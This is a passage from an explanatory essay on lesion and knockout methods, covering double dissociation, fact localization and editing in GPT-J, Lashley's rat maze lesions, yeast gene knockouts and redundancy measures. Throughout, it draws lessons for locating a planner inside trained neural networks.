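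Double dissociation can still be useful despite this result. The two sets of connections do perform different jobs, and the dissociation correctly indicates this. The mistake is to conclude from the impairments that one set is the part for abstract words and the other the part for concrete words. Networks that are distributed throughout, with no separate pathways of this kind, seem to produce only single dissociations unless they are so small that a few connections can matter by chance. So a double dissociation may be evidence that a network has some internal division of labour.

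Plaut's more troublesome finding is that random damage to the same pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were removed. Neuropsychologists often reason from single patients, and on the classical logic one patient with each deficit is enough to infer that separate parts are involved, but both patients could have damage to the same pathway. In an artificial network, a fairly simple remedy is to repeat each lesion many times with different random choices of connections and compare the full range of results.

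Recovery can also exaggerate a dissociation. To try to reproduce surface dyslexia, in which patients have particular trouble with uncommon words that break the usual spelling rules, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and then retrained it. Immediately after the damage, the network had only slightly more trouble with such words than its general decline would explain, but retraining turned this into a strong dissociation. Ordinary knockouts avoid this problem because the weights stay fixed, but it would return if a researcher retrained the network after removing a part.

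In *Double Dissociation*, Davies defends the method by arguing that a double dissociation supports separate modules as the best explanation of the evidence, not the only possible one. On this view, networks like Plaut's add competing explanations, and researchers have to judge how probable each one is and how much it explains. Chater is more sceptical. He denies that double dissociation is a generally reliable way to discover the structure of the mind, and he thinks researchers should judge each deficit on its merits alongside other evidence. In practice the two positions are fairly close, since neither Davies nor Chater would infer two modules from a pair of selective losses alone.

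### Finding a place and changing it

Editing a network is another way to check a location. If an experiment has found where a network stores or computes something, that should be a good place to alter it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on facts in language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing, which is a form of activation patching. In their illustration, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduces the probability to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the loss this reverses:

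tracing effect = (restored probability − noised probability) / (original probability − noised probability)

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. Hase and colleagues measured this effect in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, for 652 facts that it stated correctly. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward block, to make the model give a chosen false answer instead.

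ROME usually edits layer 6 in GPT-J. At that layer, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

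The figures for ROME may make the disagreement look more complete than it is. The edits achieved on average 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points, on a task that used the same noisy input as the tracing. The main result also held when they located facts by setting activations to zero, which is closer to an ordinary knockout.

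To explain this, they hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. The explanation is slightly puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

This matters for any attempt to find a planner by steering it. If changing the activations at one site makes the network pursue a different plan, other sites might work equally well, including some that take no part in planning. Hase and colleagues point out that in many studies, researchers change only the site they have already identified, so they don't find out whether the same change would work elsewhere. The opposite case matters for safety, because an engineer who correctly located a planner might still find that the best place to alter its plans was in another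 layer. However, Hase and colleagues studied short factual prompts in two fairly small models, and planning may behave differently.

### What a selective loss supports

Suppose that removing a set of heads from a chess network ruins its play in puzzles that require look-ahead and leaves ordinary play intact, while removing another set does the reverse. This is good evidence of involvement, and better than a single loss, because neither general damage nor the difficulty of the puzzles explains it well. It is not yet evidence of execution. The heads might do the planning, but at least three other explanations predict the same scores:

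- The heads work out something that the planner needs, such as which squares a piece could reach in two moves.
- They carry a finished plan to the layers that choose the move.
- They keep later layers from overriding the plan. Without them the network still finds the right move but plays a safer one, much as Leela does in the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied.

The last of these is closest to Gregory's radio. A researcher could test this by checking whether the correct line of play can still be read from the remaining activations after the knockout. If it can, the network can work out the plan without the removed heads. If it can't, the heads may have computed the plan or only supplied something needed to compute it. The double dissociation adds nothing to what a single knockout shows about exclusivity.

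## What did Lashley's brain lesions show, and where did his inference fail?

The psychologist Karl Lashley varied both the size and the location of brain lesions, in enough rats to compare the two, rather than looking for double dissociations. He found that size mattered a great deal and location seemed to matter very little, and he came to doubt that a memory has a particular location in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Later researchers found places, and even individual cells, on which particular memories depend. Lashley's knockouts were careful and repeated, but the conclusion he drew from them was too broad.

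### Rats, mazes and missing cortex

Lashley developed his method with Shepherd Ivory Franz. Lashley trained rats and Franz removed parts of their brains, according to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*. Tizard's *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* credits Lashley with improving on Franz's earlier work by using enough animals for statistics and measuring each lesion after the animal's death.

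Lashley published his main results in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), for which he ran fifty rats through mazes. A hungry rat had to find its way to food, and entering a blind alley counted as an error. Some rats learned the maze before surgery, to test whether they remembered it afterwards, and others learned it only after surgery. Lashley later cut each brain into thin sections, drew the lesion on a diagram and calculated the percentage of the cortex missing.

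He then calculated the correlation between the size of the lesion and the rat's score. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger lesion always went with a worse score, and 0 would mean that size made no difference. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, a report from 1933, list these values from his earlier work:

| Task | Learning after surgery | Remembering after surgery |
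|---|---|---|
| Maze with 8 blind alleys | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Maze with 3 blind alleys | 0.65 | not listed |
| Maze with 1 blind alley | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Telling light from dark (lesions in visual cortex) | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The last row comes from *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (Lashley, 1926), an earlier report in the same series. Rats that had already learned to tell light from dark tended to forget how if they lost much of their visual cortex. But when untrained rats had the same kind of surgery, the size of the lesion made almost no difference to how fast they learned. Rats that learned the task with an intact brain needed the visual cortex to retain it, but rats could learn the same behaviour without it.

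### Mass action and equipotentiality

Lashley drew two general conclusions from the mazes:

- Mass action: the loss depends on how much cortex is missing. The more cortex a rat has left, the faster and more accurately it learns.
- Equipotentiality: within an area that serves a function, any intact part can carry the function, so it doesn't matter which part is missing.

In the notation for knockouts, where v(S) is performance with only the components in S working, mass action means that v(S) rises with the size of S. Equipotentiality means that v(S) is the same for any two sets of equal size. Neither implies that the cortex consists of copies of one complete maze-solver. If there were such copies, small lesions would have no effect, but in the 1933 experiment even rats missing less than 10% of their cortex made about one and a half times as many errors as intact rats.

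Lashley applied equipotentiality only to more complex functions, such as learning a maze. Tizard points out that only lesions of the visual cortex disturbed brightness discrimination, and Lashley accepted this. In this respect he was more cautious than Pierre Flourens, who proposed similar principles in 1824 but thought that all the senses shared the cerebral hemispheres, so they would be lost and recovered together.

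Lashley reviewed his work in *In Search of the Engram* (1950). An engram is the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex and are not isolated connections between inputs and outputs. He also remarked that the evidence sometimes made him feel that learning "just is not possible".

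### What he measured

The 1933 experiment tested both principles on many more animals, 127 with lesions and 60 without. Each rat first learned one of four mazes, with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, and nearly all then learned a fifth maze, which also had 8 blind alleys. Electrical contacts in the floor recorded the errors, and the researchers reconstructed the lesions without knowing how the rats had scored.

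The evidence for mass action was strong. On the first four mazes, the correlation between lesion size and errors ranged from 0.60 to 0.80. On the fifth maze, errors rose as follows:

| Cortex removed | Average errors |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |

Lashley and Wiley found no critical size at which performance suddenly collapsed. The curve that fitted best was

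errors = 38.39 × e^(0.0698 × L)

where L is the percentage of cortex removed. On this curve, errors double for about every 10% of the cortex that is lost.

The evidence for equipotentiality was weaker. Lashley and Wiley picked out 51 rats whose lesions lay mostly in one area and averaged about 16% of the cortex. Errors on the fifth maze averaged 154 after lesions in the motor area, 173 in the area for bodily sensation, 157 in the visual area and 92 in the auditory area. They thought the lower average for the auditory area probably reflected a real difference. Within that area, lesion size was also almost unrelated to errors (a correlation of 0.07).

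The similarity of the other three areas is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group had only 11 to 14 rats and the rats varied enormously. For the motor area, the standard error of the average works out to about 60 errors, so one area could have mattered twice as much as another without the experiment detecting it. Lashley and Wiley called their data "inconclusive" on whether all areas are exactly equivalent. They also failed to confirm a 1929 claim that brain damage makes complex mazes disproportionately harder than simple ones, although their mazes differed only in length, whereas the earlier ones had differed in layout.

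Their records give another reason to doubt that only lesion size mattered. Rats 112 and 114 had lost 25.3% and 25.4% of their cortex, but on the fifth maze rat 112 made 17 errors, fewer than the average intact rat, and rat 114 made 874. Rats with lesions performed very consistently across mazes, so this difference was not just chance. Their errors on the first maze predicted their errors on the fifth with correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. Lesion size predicted errors on the fifth maze less well, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.75 in the four groups. Intact rats' errors on one maze were only weakly related to their errors on another (correlations from −0.18 to 0.49), so the consistency must have come from the lesions.

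Lashley and Wiley suggested that the gap arose partly because the relation between lesion size and errors is curved. But they calculated their correlations from the rats' rank order, and a curve that always rises doesn't change the ranks. It seems more likely that the lesions differed in some important way that their area did not capture. Location is the obvious candidate, but Lashley and Wiley could match almost every rat that did surprisingly well with one that did badly after a practically identical lesion. The important difference either was too fine for their diagrams to show or lay in how each rat had come to solve mazes.

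### Hunter's objection

The psychologist Walter Hunter proposed the best-known alternative, and Ivan Pavlov made a similar argument. A rat can find its way by sight, touch, hearing, smell and the feeling of its own movements. Suppose each sense depends on its own part of the cortex. A rat that loses one part can still use the other senses, so no single lesion abolishes the habit. A larger lesion removes more of the cues, so the rat does worse. The result would look like mass action and roughly like equipotentiality, although no part of the cortex had taken over the work of any other.

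Hunter (1930) compared running a maze to typewriting or dancing and complained that nobody had yet adequately explained how the senses control any such skill. He thought Lashley had concluded prematurely that a central memory trace controlled the maze habit.

Lashley replied in 1931 that the two kinds of damage had very different effects. If a lesion in the visual cortex hurts a rat only by depriving it of sight, then blinding the rat should do as much harm. In his experiments, rats learned mazes about as well after he removed their eyes, or cut the pathways in the spinal cord that carry the feeling of movement. Lesions in the corresponding parts of the cortex did much more damage. In 1943 he reported that rats that were already blind lost the maze habit when he removed their visual cortex. (Tizard lists removing the visual cortex of blind rats among the operations that left learning unaffected,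 but the subtitle of Lashley's report is *Loss of the maze habit after occipital lesions in blind rats*.)

Other experiments suggested that the location of a lesion matters. Tizard describes a 1941 experiment in which rats lost about 10% of their cortex, all within the visual area, and then learned mazes in the dark as well as normal rats. Pickett (1952) trained blind rats in a maze that they had to learn by the feeling of their movements. Lesions towards the front of the cortex caused some loss of the habit, and lesions in the visual area caused little. The experiments that cut the spinal pathways also had a problem, because signals about movement may have reached the brain by another route.

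Lashley's reply is a good answer to the simplest version of Hunter's argument. If removing the visual cortex makes a blind rat worse at running a maze, it must do something for maze running besides seeing. But it might do something specific, such as keeping track of direction, that the motor cortex doesn't do. To establish equipotentiality, Lashley needed evidence that different areas contribute the same thing, but he only had evidence that losing them causes a similar number of errors.

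The error count could not settle this because learning a maze requires several abilities. Lashley and Wiley mention forming associations with particular cues, keeping a sense of direction and learning from being blocked in an alley, and they admit that too little was known about any of these. They concluded only that their mazes measured some function common to learning different mazes. Their large lesions often crossed several areas and could have damaged several abilities at once.

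### Smaller lesions in better places

If some areas matter more than others, small lesions should show this more clearly than large ones, which tend to hit something important wherever they are. Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, tested this with the maze design Lashley had used for his most complex task. They trained 22 rats, tested their memory of the maze ten days later, operated, and tested them again after another ten days. Six rats lost part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. Six lost cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, five lost the frontal tip, and five had surgery that left the brain intact.

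The rats with parietal or inner frontal lesions made significantly more errors than before, but the rats with frontal-tip lesions or intact brains did not. The parietal and frontal-tip lesions were of similar size, so the difference between those groups is direct evidence against equipotentiality in the task that was supposed to show it best. The deficits were small, however, compared with those of Lashley's rats with lesions above 15%, so mass action may still roughly describe the effects of extensive damage.

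Thomas and Weir's account also suggests how Lashley missed this. Small lesions seemed harmless partly because of where they were. Nine of his rats had lesions covering between 4.5% and 8.7% of the cortex and remembered the maze well, but none of them had lost as much as 5% of the cortex in the parietal area, and none had damage to the inner frontal area. Lashley didn't include the inner surfaces of the hemispheres when he calculated the percentage of cortex removed.

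### Memories that researchers did locate

Lashley also looked mainly in the cortex. Lashley and Wiley checked for accidental damage to deeper structures and found no effect on maze scores. But these injuries were small, and the cerebellum was not among the structures they graded.

The cerebellum turned out to be essential for one simple kind of memory. Richard Thompson and his colleagues played a tone to rabbits and followed it with a puff of air to the eye, until the rabbits blinked at the tone alone. *Cerebellum* (McCormick and Thompson, 1984) reports that the rabbits stopped blinking at the tone after a small region deep in the cerebellum, on the same side as the trained eye, was destroyed. They still blinked at the puff, so they could feel the air and move the eyelid. They could also learn the response with the other eye.

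This alone would not show that the memory was in the cerebellum, because the region might only have carried the learned signal to the eyelid. Krupa, Thompson and Thompson (1993), in *Localization of a memory trace in the mammalian brain*, tested this by using a drug to temporarily switch off parts of the pathway during training. When they switched off the cerebellar region, the rabbits learned nothing and had to start from the beginning once the drug wore off. When they switched off the red nucleus, a later stage on the route to the eyelid, the rabbits didn't blink during training but produced the learned response as soon as the drug wore off, so they had learned normally while the output was blocked. Permanent lesions at either site would have abolished the blink, so they could not have shown which site was needed for learning.

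Two later experiments on mice targeted individual cells instead of a region. In *Selective Erasure of a Fear Memory* (2009), Han, Kushner and colleagues altered a scattered minority of neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region involved in learned fear. They gave these neurons extra CREB, a protein that makes a neuron more likely to take part in storing a new memory, and a genetic switch that allowed a toxin to kill them later. After the mice learned to fear a tone that came with a shock, the researchers killed the altered neurons. The mice no longer froze at the tone, although they could learn to fear it again. In control mice, killing a similar number of neurons that lacked the extra CREB in the same region left the memory intact.

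In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues labelled hippocampal neurons that were active while mice received shocks in one chamber, which made those cells respond to light. When the researchers later shone light on the cells while the mice were in a different chamber, where nothing bad had happened to them, the mice froze. Mice did not freeze if they had received no shocks, or if the labelled cells had been active in another harmless chamber instead.

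These experiments succeeded because the cells that take part in a memory are mixed in with many that don't. A cut through the region kills some of both and usually leaves some of the memory's cells alive, so its effect depends mostly on how much tissue it removes. The clearest evidence comes from the control mice of Han and colleagues, in which the number of cells and the region were about the same and only the choice of cells differed. A small set of cells can therefore be necessary for a memory without being grouped together where a surgeon could cut them out. The same could be true of a planner in a neural network.

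Neither experiment shows that the memory is in only one region. Stimulating cells in the hippocampus may recall a memory by activating cells elsewhere. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* (Roy, Park and colleagues, 2022) examined 247 regions in mice that had learned to fear a place, and identified 117 as likely to hold part of the memory. Reactivating the labelled cells in several regions together produced stronger recall than reactivating them in one. Lashley was therefore right that a memory can be widely spread, but he was wrong to treat the tissue it is spread through as interchangeable.

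The later experiments also don't refute everything Lashley said about mazes. He had restricted equipotentiality to complex tasks, and learning to blink or to fear a tone is much simpler than learning a route with eight blind alleys. Thomas and Weir's evidence is less dramatic but bears more directly on his claim.

### Two explanations of the same curve

The physiologist Hermann Munk had already described something like mass action in 1890. He held that any lesion of the cortex reduces intelligence, and that larger lesions reduce it more. He thought this was because each part of the cortex holds its own perceptions and memories, and intelligence draws on all of them. But Lashley explained a similar pattern by a single function that the whole cortex shares.

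The curve from 1933 is also consistent with strict localization. A hypothetical cortex could have ten regions of equal size, each doing a different job that helps in a maze and that no other region can do. Losing any one region could double the number of errors. The fitted curve gives 38.39 errors for an intact rat, so losing one, two or three regions would produce about 77, 154 and 307 errors. The curve gives 77, 155 and 312 for lesions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Lesions of equal size would also do equal damage wherever they were, so this strictly localized cortex would pass Lashley's test for equipotentiality.

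To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher would have to score each job separately. A rat that had lost its sense of direction should make different mistakes from one that had forgotten its last turn. But if the whole cortex shared one function, lesions in different places should produce the same mixture of mistakes. The same ambiguity arises when a neural network's planning gets steadily worse as a researcher removes more of its components. The components might share one planning process, or each might do a separate job that good plans require.

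## Why do many gene knockouts have no visible effect?

A geneticist can delete one gene and leave the rest of the genome intact, whereas a brain lesion destroys all the cells in the damaged area. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes carry the instructions for a protein. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and builds the protein from that copy. In *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002) deleted 5,916 genes of baker's yeast, about 96% of those then known, one per strain. Deleting any one of 1,105 genes (18.7%) stopped the cells from growing in a rich, sugary medium. About 15% of the surviving strains grew more slowly than normal. Deleting any one of the other genes, roughly 70% of the total, had no effect that this experiment could detect.

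### Whether a deletion matters depends on the test

Rich medium supplies much of what yeast cells would otherwise have to make, so Giaever and colleagues tested the strains in harder conditions. Each strain carried two short DNA bar codes that identified it, which let them grow all the strains together and count each one afterwards. The faster a strain's bar codes disappeared from the mixture, the more its missing gene had mattered. When the medium lacked lysine, a building block of proteins, they identified every gene already known to take part in making lysine. They also identified ten genes that nobody had previously linked to growth on the sugar galactose, although this is one of the best-studied processes in yeast.

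*Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* recounts later experiments that tested gene deletions under many chemical and environmental stresses. Across 1,144 tests, 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one condition. Needing a gene for the best growth is a much weaker requirement than needing it to live, but the result means that when a deletion seems harmless, we can conclude only that the gene made no measurable difference under the conditions tested. Similarly, an attention head whose removal does nothing on one set of chess puzzles might matter in endgames, or in positions where the network's heuristics fail.

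Giaever and colleagues also checked whether a gene's activity shows that the cell needs it. When they moved yeast to galactose, the cell needed less than 7% of the genes that produced significantly more mRNA for its best growth there. In a concentrated solution of the sugar alcohol sorbitol, the figure was 0.34%. Many of the genes that the cell did need showed no significant change in activity. The researchers found this surprising and suggested that stressed cells may switch on many genes of which only a few help, or that duplicate genes may hide some of the effects of a knockout. A component that becomes more active whenever a network plans is therefore a candidate for a knockout, but its activity is weak evidence that planning depends on it.

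### Duplicates, substitutes and detours

Some deletions are harmless because the gene was doing nothing at the time. In other cases the gene was contributing, but the cell can function without it. Ay and Krakauer separate these cases mathematically by measuring both how much a part contributes to the intact network and how much the network's function changes when the part is removed. A part can score high on the first measure and low on the second. This can happen in a cell in several ways.

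The simplest explanation is that the genome contains a second copy of the gene. Stretches of DNA are often duplicated during evolution, and the two copies can then drift apart. In the yeast collection, 8.5% of the non-essential genes had a similar gene elsewhere in the genome, compared with 1% of the essential ones, as we would expect if duplicates protect the cell. But 8.5% is far too few to explain most of the harmless deletions, even allowing for some closely duplicated genes that the researchers left out because they could not delete them separately.

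A duplicate gene does not guarantee protection either. Zebrafish have two similar muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. According to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, fish without a working *smyd1b* developed muscle disease, and researchers could rescue them by making them produce extra *smyd1a*. Enough *smyd1a* could therefore compensate for the loss, but the fish did not increase its activity on their own, and the normal amount was evidently too little.

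Structurally different components can produce the same result, which biologists call degeneracy. Yeast, for example, can get aromatic amino acids, another group of protein building blocks, in two ways. It can make them with enzymes from genes such as *ARO1*, or import them through transporter proteins. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2016) reports that losing *ARO1* did much more harm than expected in cells that also lacked one of the transporter genes *BAP2* and *TAT1*. An enzyme and a transporter have little in common, so a researcher who searched for a backup among genes similar to *ARO1* would not have found one. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) describes the same pattern in brain damage, where two lesions together can cause a larger deficit than the sum of their separate effects.

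Sometimes the missing gene's work spreads along other routes through the network instead of passing to a single part. Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer (2005), in *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness*, fed yeast mutants a heavy form of carbon and traced which chemical reactions it had passed through. Some of the missing genes had been inactive under the conditions tested, and some had duplicates. In other mutants, material flowed through alternative pathways instead.

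Biologists call this kind of protection distributed robustness, and it seems to be the more common kind in yeast. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction* attributes only a small fraction of the compensation for lost genes to closely related genes and most of it to unrelated ones. The boundary between distributed robustness and degeneracy is vague, and some biologists use the terms interchangeably. An experimenter can find and remove a substitute like *BAP2*, but there may be no obvious second target when the lost gene's work has spread over twenty reactions.

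### When a mutation switches on its own backup

Cells can also respond to a mutation by increasing the activity of related genes, whereas the mechanisms above require no response to the damage itself. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) says the first report of such a response to a gene knockout came from yeast in 1969. Interest revived when researchers studying zebrafish, the plant *Arabidopsis* and mice noticed that two ways of removing a gene's product often gave different results.

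A knockout permanently changes a gene's DNA. A knockdown instead interferes temporarily with the gene's mRNA, for example by injecting a synthetic molecule called a morpholino that binds to it. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* summarizes what Rossi and colleagues found for *egfl7*, a gene that helps blood vessels develop. Zebrafish with the knockdown had severely malformed vessels, while zebrafish with the mutation had no obvious defects, even though a knockout is permanent and usually more complete. The mutants, but not the knockdown fish, also had more active genes for Emilins, proteins that, like Egfl7, belong to the material surrounding cells. The same paper describes a similar case in which knocking down a muscle gene, *actc1b*, caused severe muscle disease, but fish with a mutation in the gene had only mild defects because a related gene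 became more active.

A less interesting explanation is that morpholinos can be toxic or bind to the wrong mRNA. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024) attributes many of the disagreements in zebrafish to these problems. A good check is to inject the morpholino into fish that already have the mutation. These mutants should be harmed as much as normal fish if the morpholino is hitting other targets, but less if it is removing the intended product, because they have little of that product left and have already compensated. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports this check on another blood-vessel gene, at a dose low enough to avoid a common sign of toxicity. The mutants' arteries grew significantly longer than those of normal fish given the same injection, which supports compensation in that case.

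The trigger appears to be the faulty mRNA, not the missing protein. Many mutations create a premature stop signal, and cells break down mRNA that contains one. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* (2024) found that such a mutation in the zebrafish gene *appb* raised the activity of two related genes. The rise required the breakdown of the mutant mRNA and did not depend on the amount of protein. This would explain why the two methods disagree, since a morpholino can block a protein without causing the mRNA to break down.

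It also suggests that this mechanism contributed little to the yeast results. Giaever and colleagues removed each gene from its start signal to its stop signal, which leaves no faulty copy for the cell to break down.

How often the response occurs is harder to predict. The *appb* researchers saw it in human cells developing into neurons, but only at an early stage, and could not detect it in the brains of adult zebrafish. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* describes a case in which older fish showed the response but younger ones did not.

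A clean knockdown of *egfl7* comes closer to showing what the gene does in a normal fish, while the knockout shows how well a fish can function if it develops without the gene. A geneticist who had only the mutants might have concluded that *egfl7* has little to do with blood vessels.

### Deleting genes in pairs

If cells have so many ways to compensate for a missing gene, deleting two genes at once should reveal some of them. Geneticists call a pair synthetic lethal if the cell survives either deletion alone but dies from both. Deutscher and colleagues describe an early large search that tested some 600,000 pairs of yeast genes and found about 4,000 such pairs, or roughly 0.65%. These pairs involved about 1,000 genes, almost all non-essential.

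Costanzo and colleagues extended the search to most of the genome. They built more than 23 million double mutants, covering 5,416 genes, and measured how well each one grew. About 550,000 pairs had a negative interaction, meaning that the two mutations together did more damage than expected, as with copies of a planner. Synthetic lethality is the extreme case. About 350,000 pairs had a positive interaction, meaning less damage than expected. At a moderately strict threshold, the average gene had about 100 negative interactions, or 2% of the genes tested with it, and 65 positive ones. Essential genes had around five times as many interactions as the others.

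The sign of an interaction is harder to interpret than the examples with two planning components suggest. Deleting two members of the same non-essential protein complex, a group of proteins that work as one unit, often did no more harm than deleting one. This is a positive interaction, as in a chain. But among essential complexes, 63% of the pairs had a negative interaction. Deleting an essential gene kills the cell, so the researchers used versions of these genes that worked poorly at the chosen temperature. A cell could tolerate one weakened part in an essential complex much better than two.

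So two parts of the same mechanism can interact positively when both are removed and negatively when both are only weakened. A researcher who only weakens attention heads, or replaces their activity with an average that still carries some useful information, could mistake successive steps in one process for redundant copies.

A gene's interactions were more informative when considered together. Costanzo and colleagues gave each gene a profile of its interactions with every other gene tested, using growth as the only measure, and grouped genes with similar profiles. The tightest groups often corresponded to known protein complexes and pathways. These combined into larger groups for processes such as DNA repair, and then into groups for whole compartments of the cell.

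The researchers could also use the groups to make testable predictions about what genes do. For example, an essential gene of unknown function had an interaction profile like those of genes that help finish the ends of mRNA molecules. When the researchers disabled it, the cells finished their mRNA badly. Interaction profiles might identify modules in a trained network in the same way, even if single knockouts show only that many components matter slightly.

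Knocking out genes in pairs still doesn't reveal the effect of every gene. Costanzo and colleagues found unusually few interactions for one family of transporter genes, probably because the family has so many interchangeable members that the cell can lose two without harm. About 1,000 genes, a fifth of the total, showed few interactions of any kind.

The evidence for larger combinations comes from simulation. In an earlier study of a computer model of yeast metabolism, Deutscher's group found that 74% of the genes contributed to growth when they allowed multiple knockouts, compared with the 13% that single knockouts showed to be essential. They later simulated every pair of non-essential genes in the model, and random samples of two million triples and two million sets of four. They counted a set as lethal only if the cell could survive every smaller deletion within it. The number of lethal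 sets rose with size, to about 200,000 sets of four. But the model has nearly 3 billion sets of four, so only about one in 15,000 was lethal, and a random search is less likely to find a lethal set as the sets get larger.

The larger knockouts also showed that a gene that seemed to have one narrow role often contributed to several. On the narrower tasks, which covered 41 products that a growing cell needs, single knockouts linked 148 genes to at least one product, with 970 links in all. Multiple knockouts linked 341 genes, with more than 2,600 links. When the researchers grouped the products by shared genes, they correctly put the amino acids together only when they used the results from multiple knockouts.

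### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, wanted to distinguish parts that do the same thing because they are alike from parts that do the same thing although they differ. The distinction matters because parts that differ may act alike in one context and produce different outputs in another. Mueller's two neurons would be an example, since they look interchangeable on questions about countries, but one responds to geography and the other to politics.

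The measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that a system has *n* components. A researcher makes *k* of them vary at random and measures how much information the output then carries about their values. Let I(k) be the average over every possible choice of *k* components. Then:

redundancy = n × I(1) − I(n)

degeneracy = the sum, for k from 1 to n, of [I(k) − (k/n) × I(n)]

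Redundancy is the sum of the components' separate influences on the output minus their joint influence. Degeneracy compares the influence of groups of every size with their proportional share of the total. Half of the components, for example, have a proportional share of half. Degeneracy is high when groups of intermediate size have much more influence than their proportional share.

For a small example, take four components, A, B, C and D, each of which can have any value from 0 to 4. Those that the researcher doesn't vary stay at 0. Sums wrap around, so that 4 + 1 gives 0. The components could affect the output in three ways:

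- Separately. The output has four digits, one for each component.
- Identically. The output is one digit, A + B + C + D.
- With overlap. The output has two digits, A + C + D and B + C + 2D.

With overlap, any single component can produce five different outputs and any two can produce all 25, so a third adds nothing. Counting information in digits gives:

| Components varied | Separate | Identical | Overlapping |
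|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Redundancy** | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Degeneracy** | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

Redundancy is highest when components have identical effects, while overlapping but different effects give the highest degeneracy. With only two components, degeneracy always equals half the redundancy, so the measures can distinguish them only in systems with more than two components.

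Both measures describe how the components can affect the output, not how good the output is. A chess network could have high degeneracy and still play badly after a single knockout. The measures can also mislead when parts stop varying. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, cut connections in simulated gene networks of ten on-off units and found that degeneracy unexpectedly increased. They suspected that the units that were cut off had frozen in one state, and that the measure could not distinguish this from robustness. When they made every unit flip occasionally at random, cutting connections reduced degeneracy.

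### What carries over to trained networks

Of these explanations, the dependence on the test carries over most directly to neural networks, where it is also easier to study. Yeast evolved under conditions nobody recorded, so geneticists have to guess which stresses make a seemingly idle gene matter. A network was shaped by its training data, and researchers who have that data can sample from it to look for inputs on which a component matters.

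Dissimilar components are probably also important as substitutes in neural networks, though not necessarily in the proportions found in yeast. A search for a backup planner could therefore miss it by checking only components that resemble the one removed. Exact duplicates may be less common in networks than in genomes, because ordinary gradient descent has no equivalent of gene duplication, which copies a gene in one step. Similar components can still develop separately during training.

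Neural networks do not actively compensate for an ordinary knockout the way zebrafish can for a mutation. A cell has time to respond to a mutation, and its response can change how the animal develops. A network's weights stay fixed during an ordinary knockout, so any compensation must come from the existing weights within the same run. In Leela, only the layers after the knockout can respond. The recurrent Sokoban network has slightly more opportunity to compensate because earlier layers can respond on later passes.

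An ordinary knockout in a neural network is therefore closer to the *egfl7* knockdown than to the mutant. The mutant corresponds to a network trained from the start without the component, or retrained after losing it. If such a network planned well, that would show that training can produce a planner without the component, but not whether the component did the planning in the original network.

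## Have lesions localized goal-directed behaviour in animals?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. Psychologists call the first goal-directed action and the second habit. The two look the same, but psychologists had a way to tell them apart before they looked for the brain areas responsible. This makes their work the closest biological precedent for trying to locate an optimizer.

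"Goal-directed" has a stricter meaning here than it did for the bottle cap, because the action has to depend on what the animal knows about the action's outcome. This is close to looking one step ahead, but it doesn't require search, since the rat need not compare several plans.

### Two tests for goal-directed action

The more common test is outcome devaluation:

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food, such as sugar solution.
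2. Make that food less valuable while the rat is away from the lever. The researcher can let the rat eat its fill of it, or give the rat the food and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill and puts it off the taste.
3. Return the rat to the lever, deliver no food, and count the presses.

The action is goal-directed if the rat presses less than it would for a food that had kept its value, and a habit if it presses as much as before. To press less, the rat must have combined two things it learned separately: that pressing brings sugar, and that sugar is no longer worth having.

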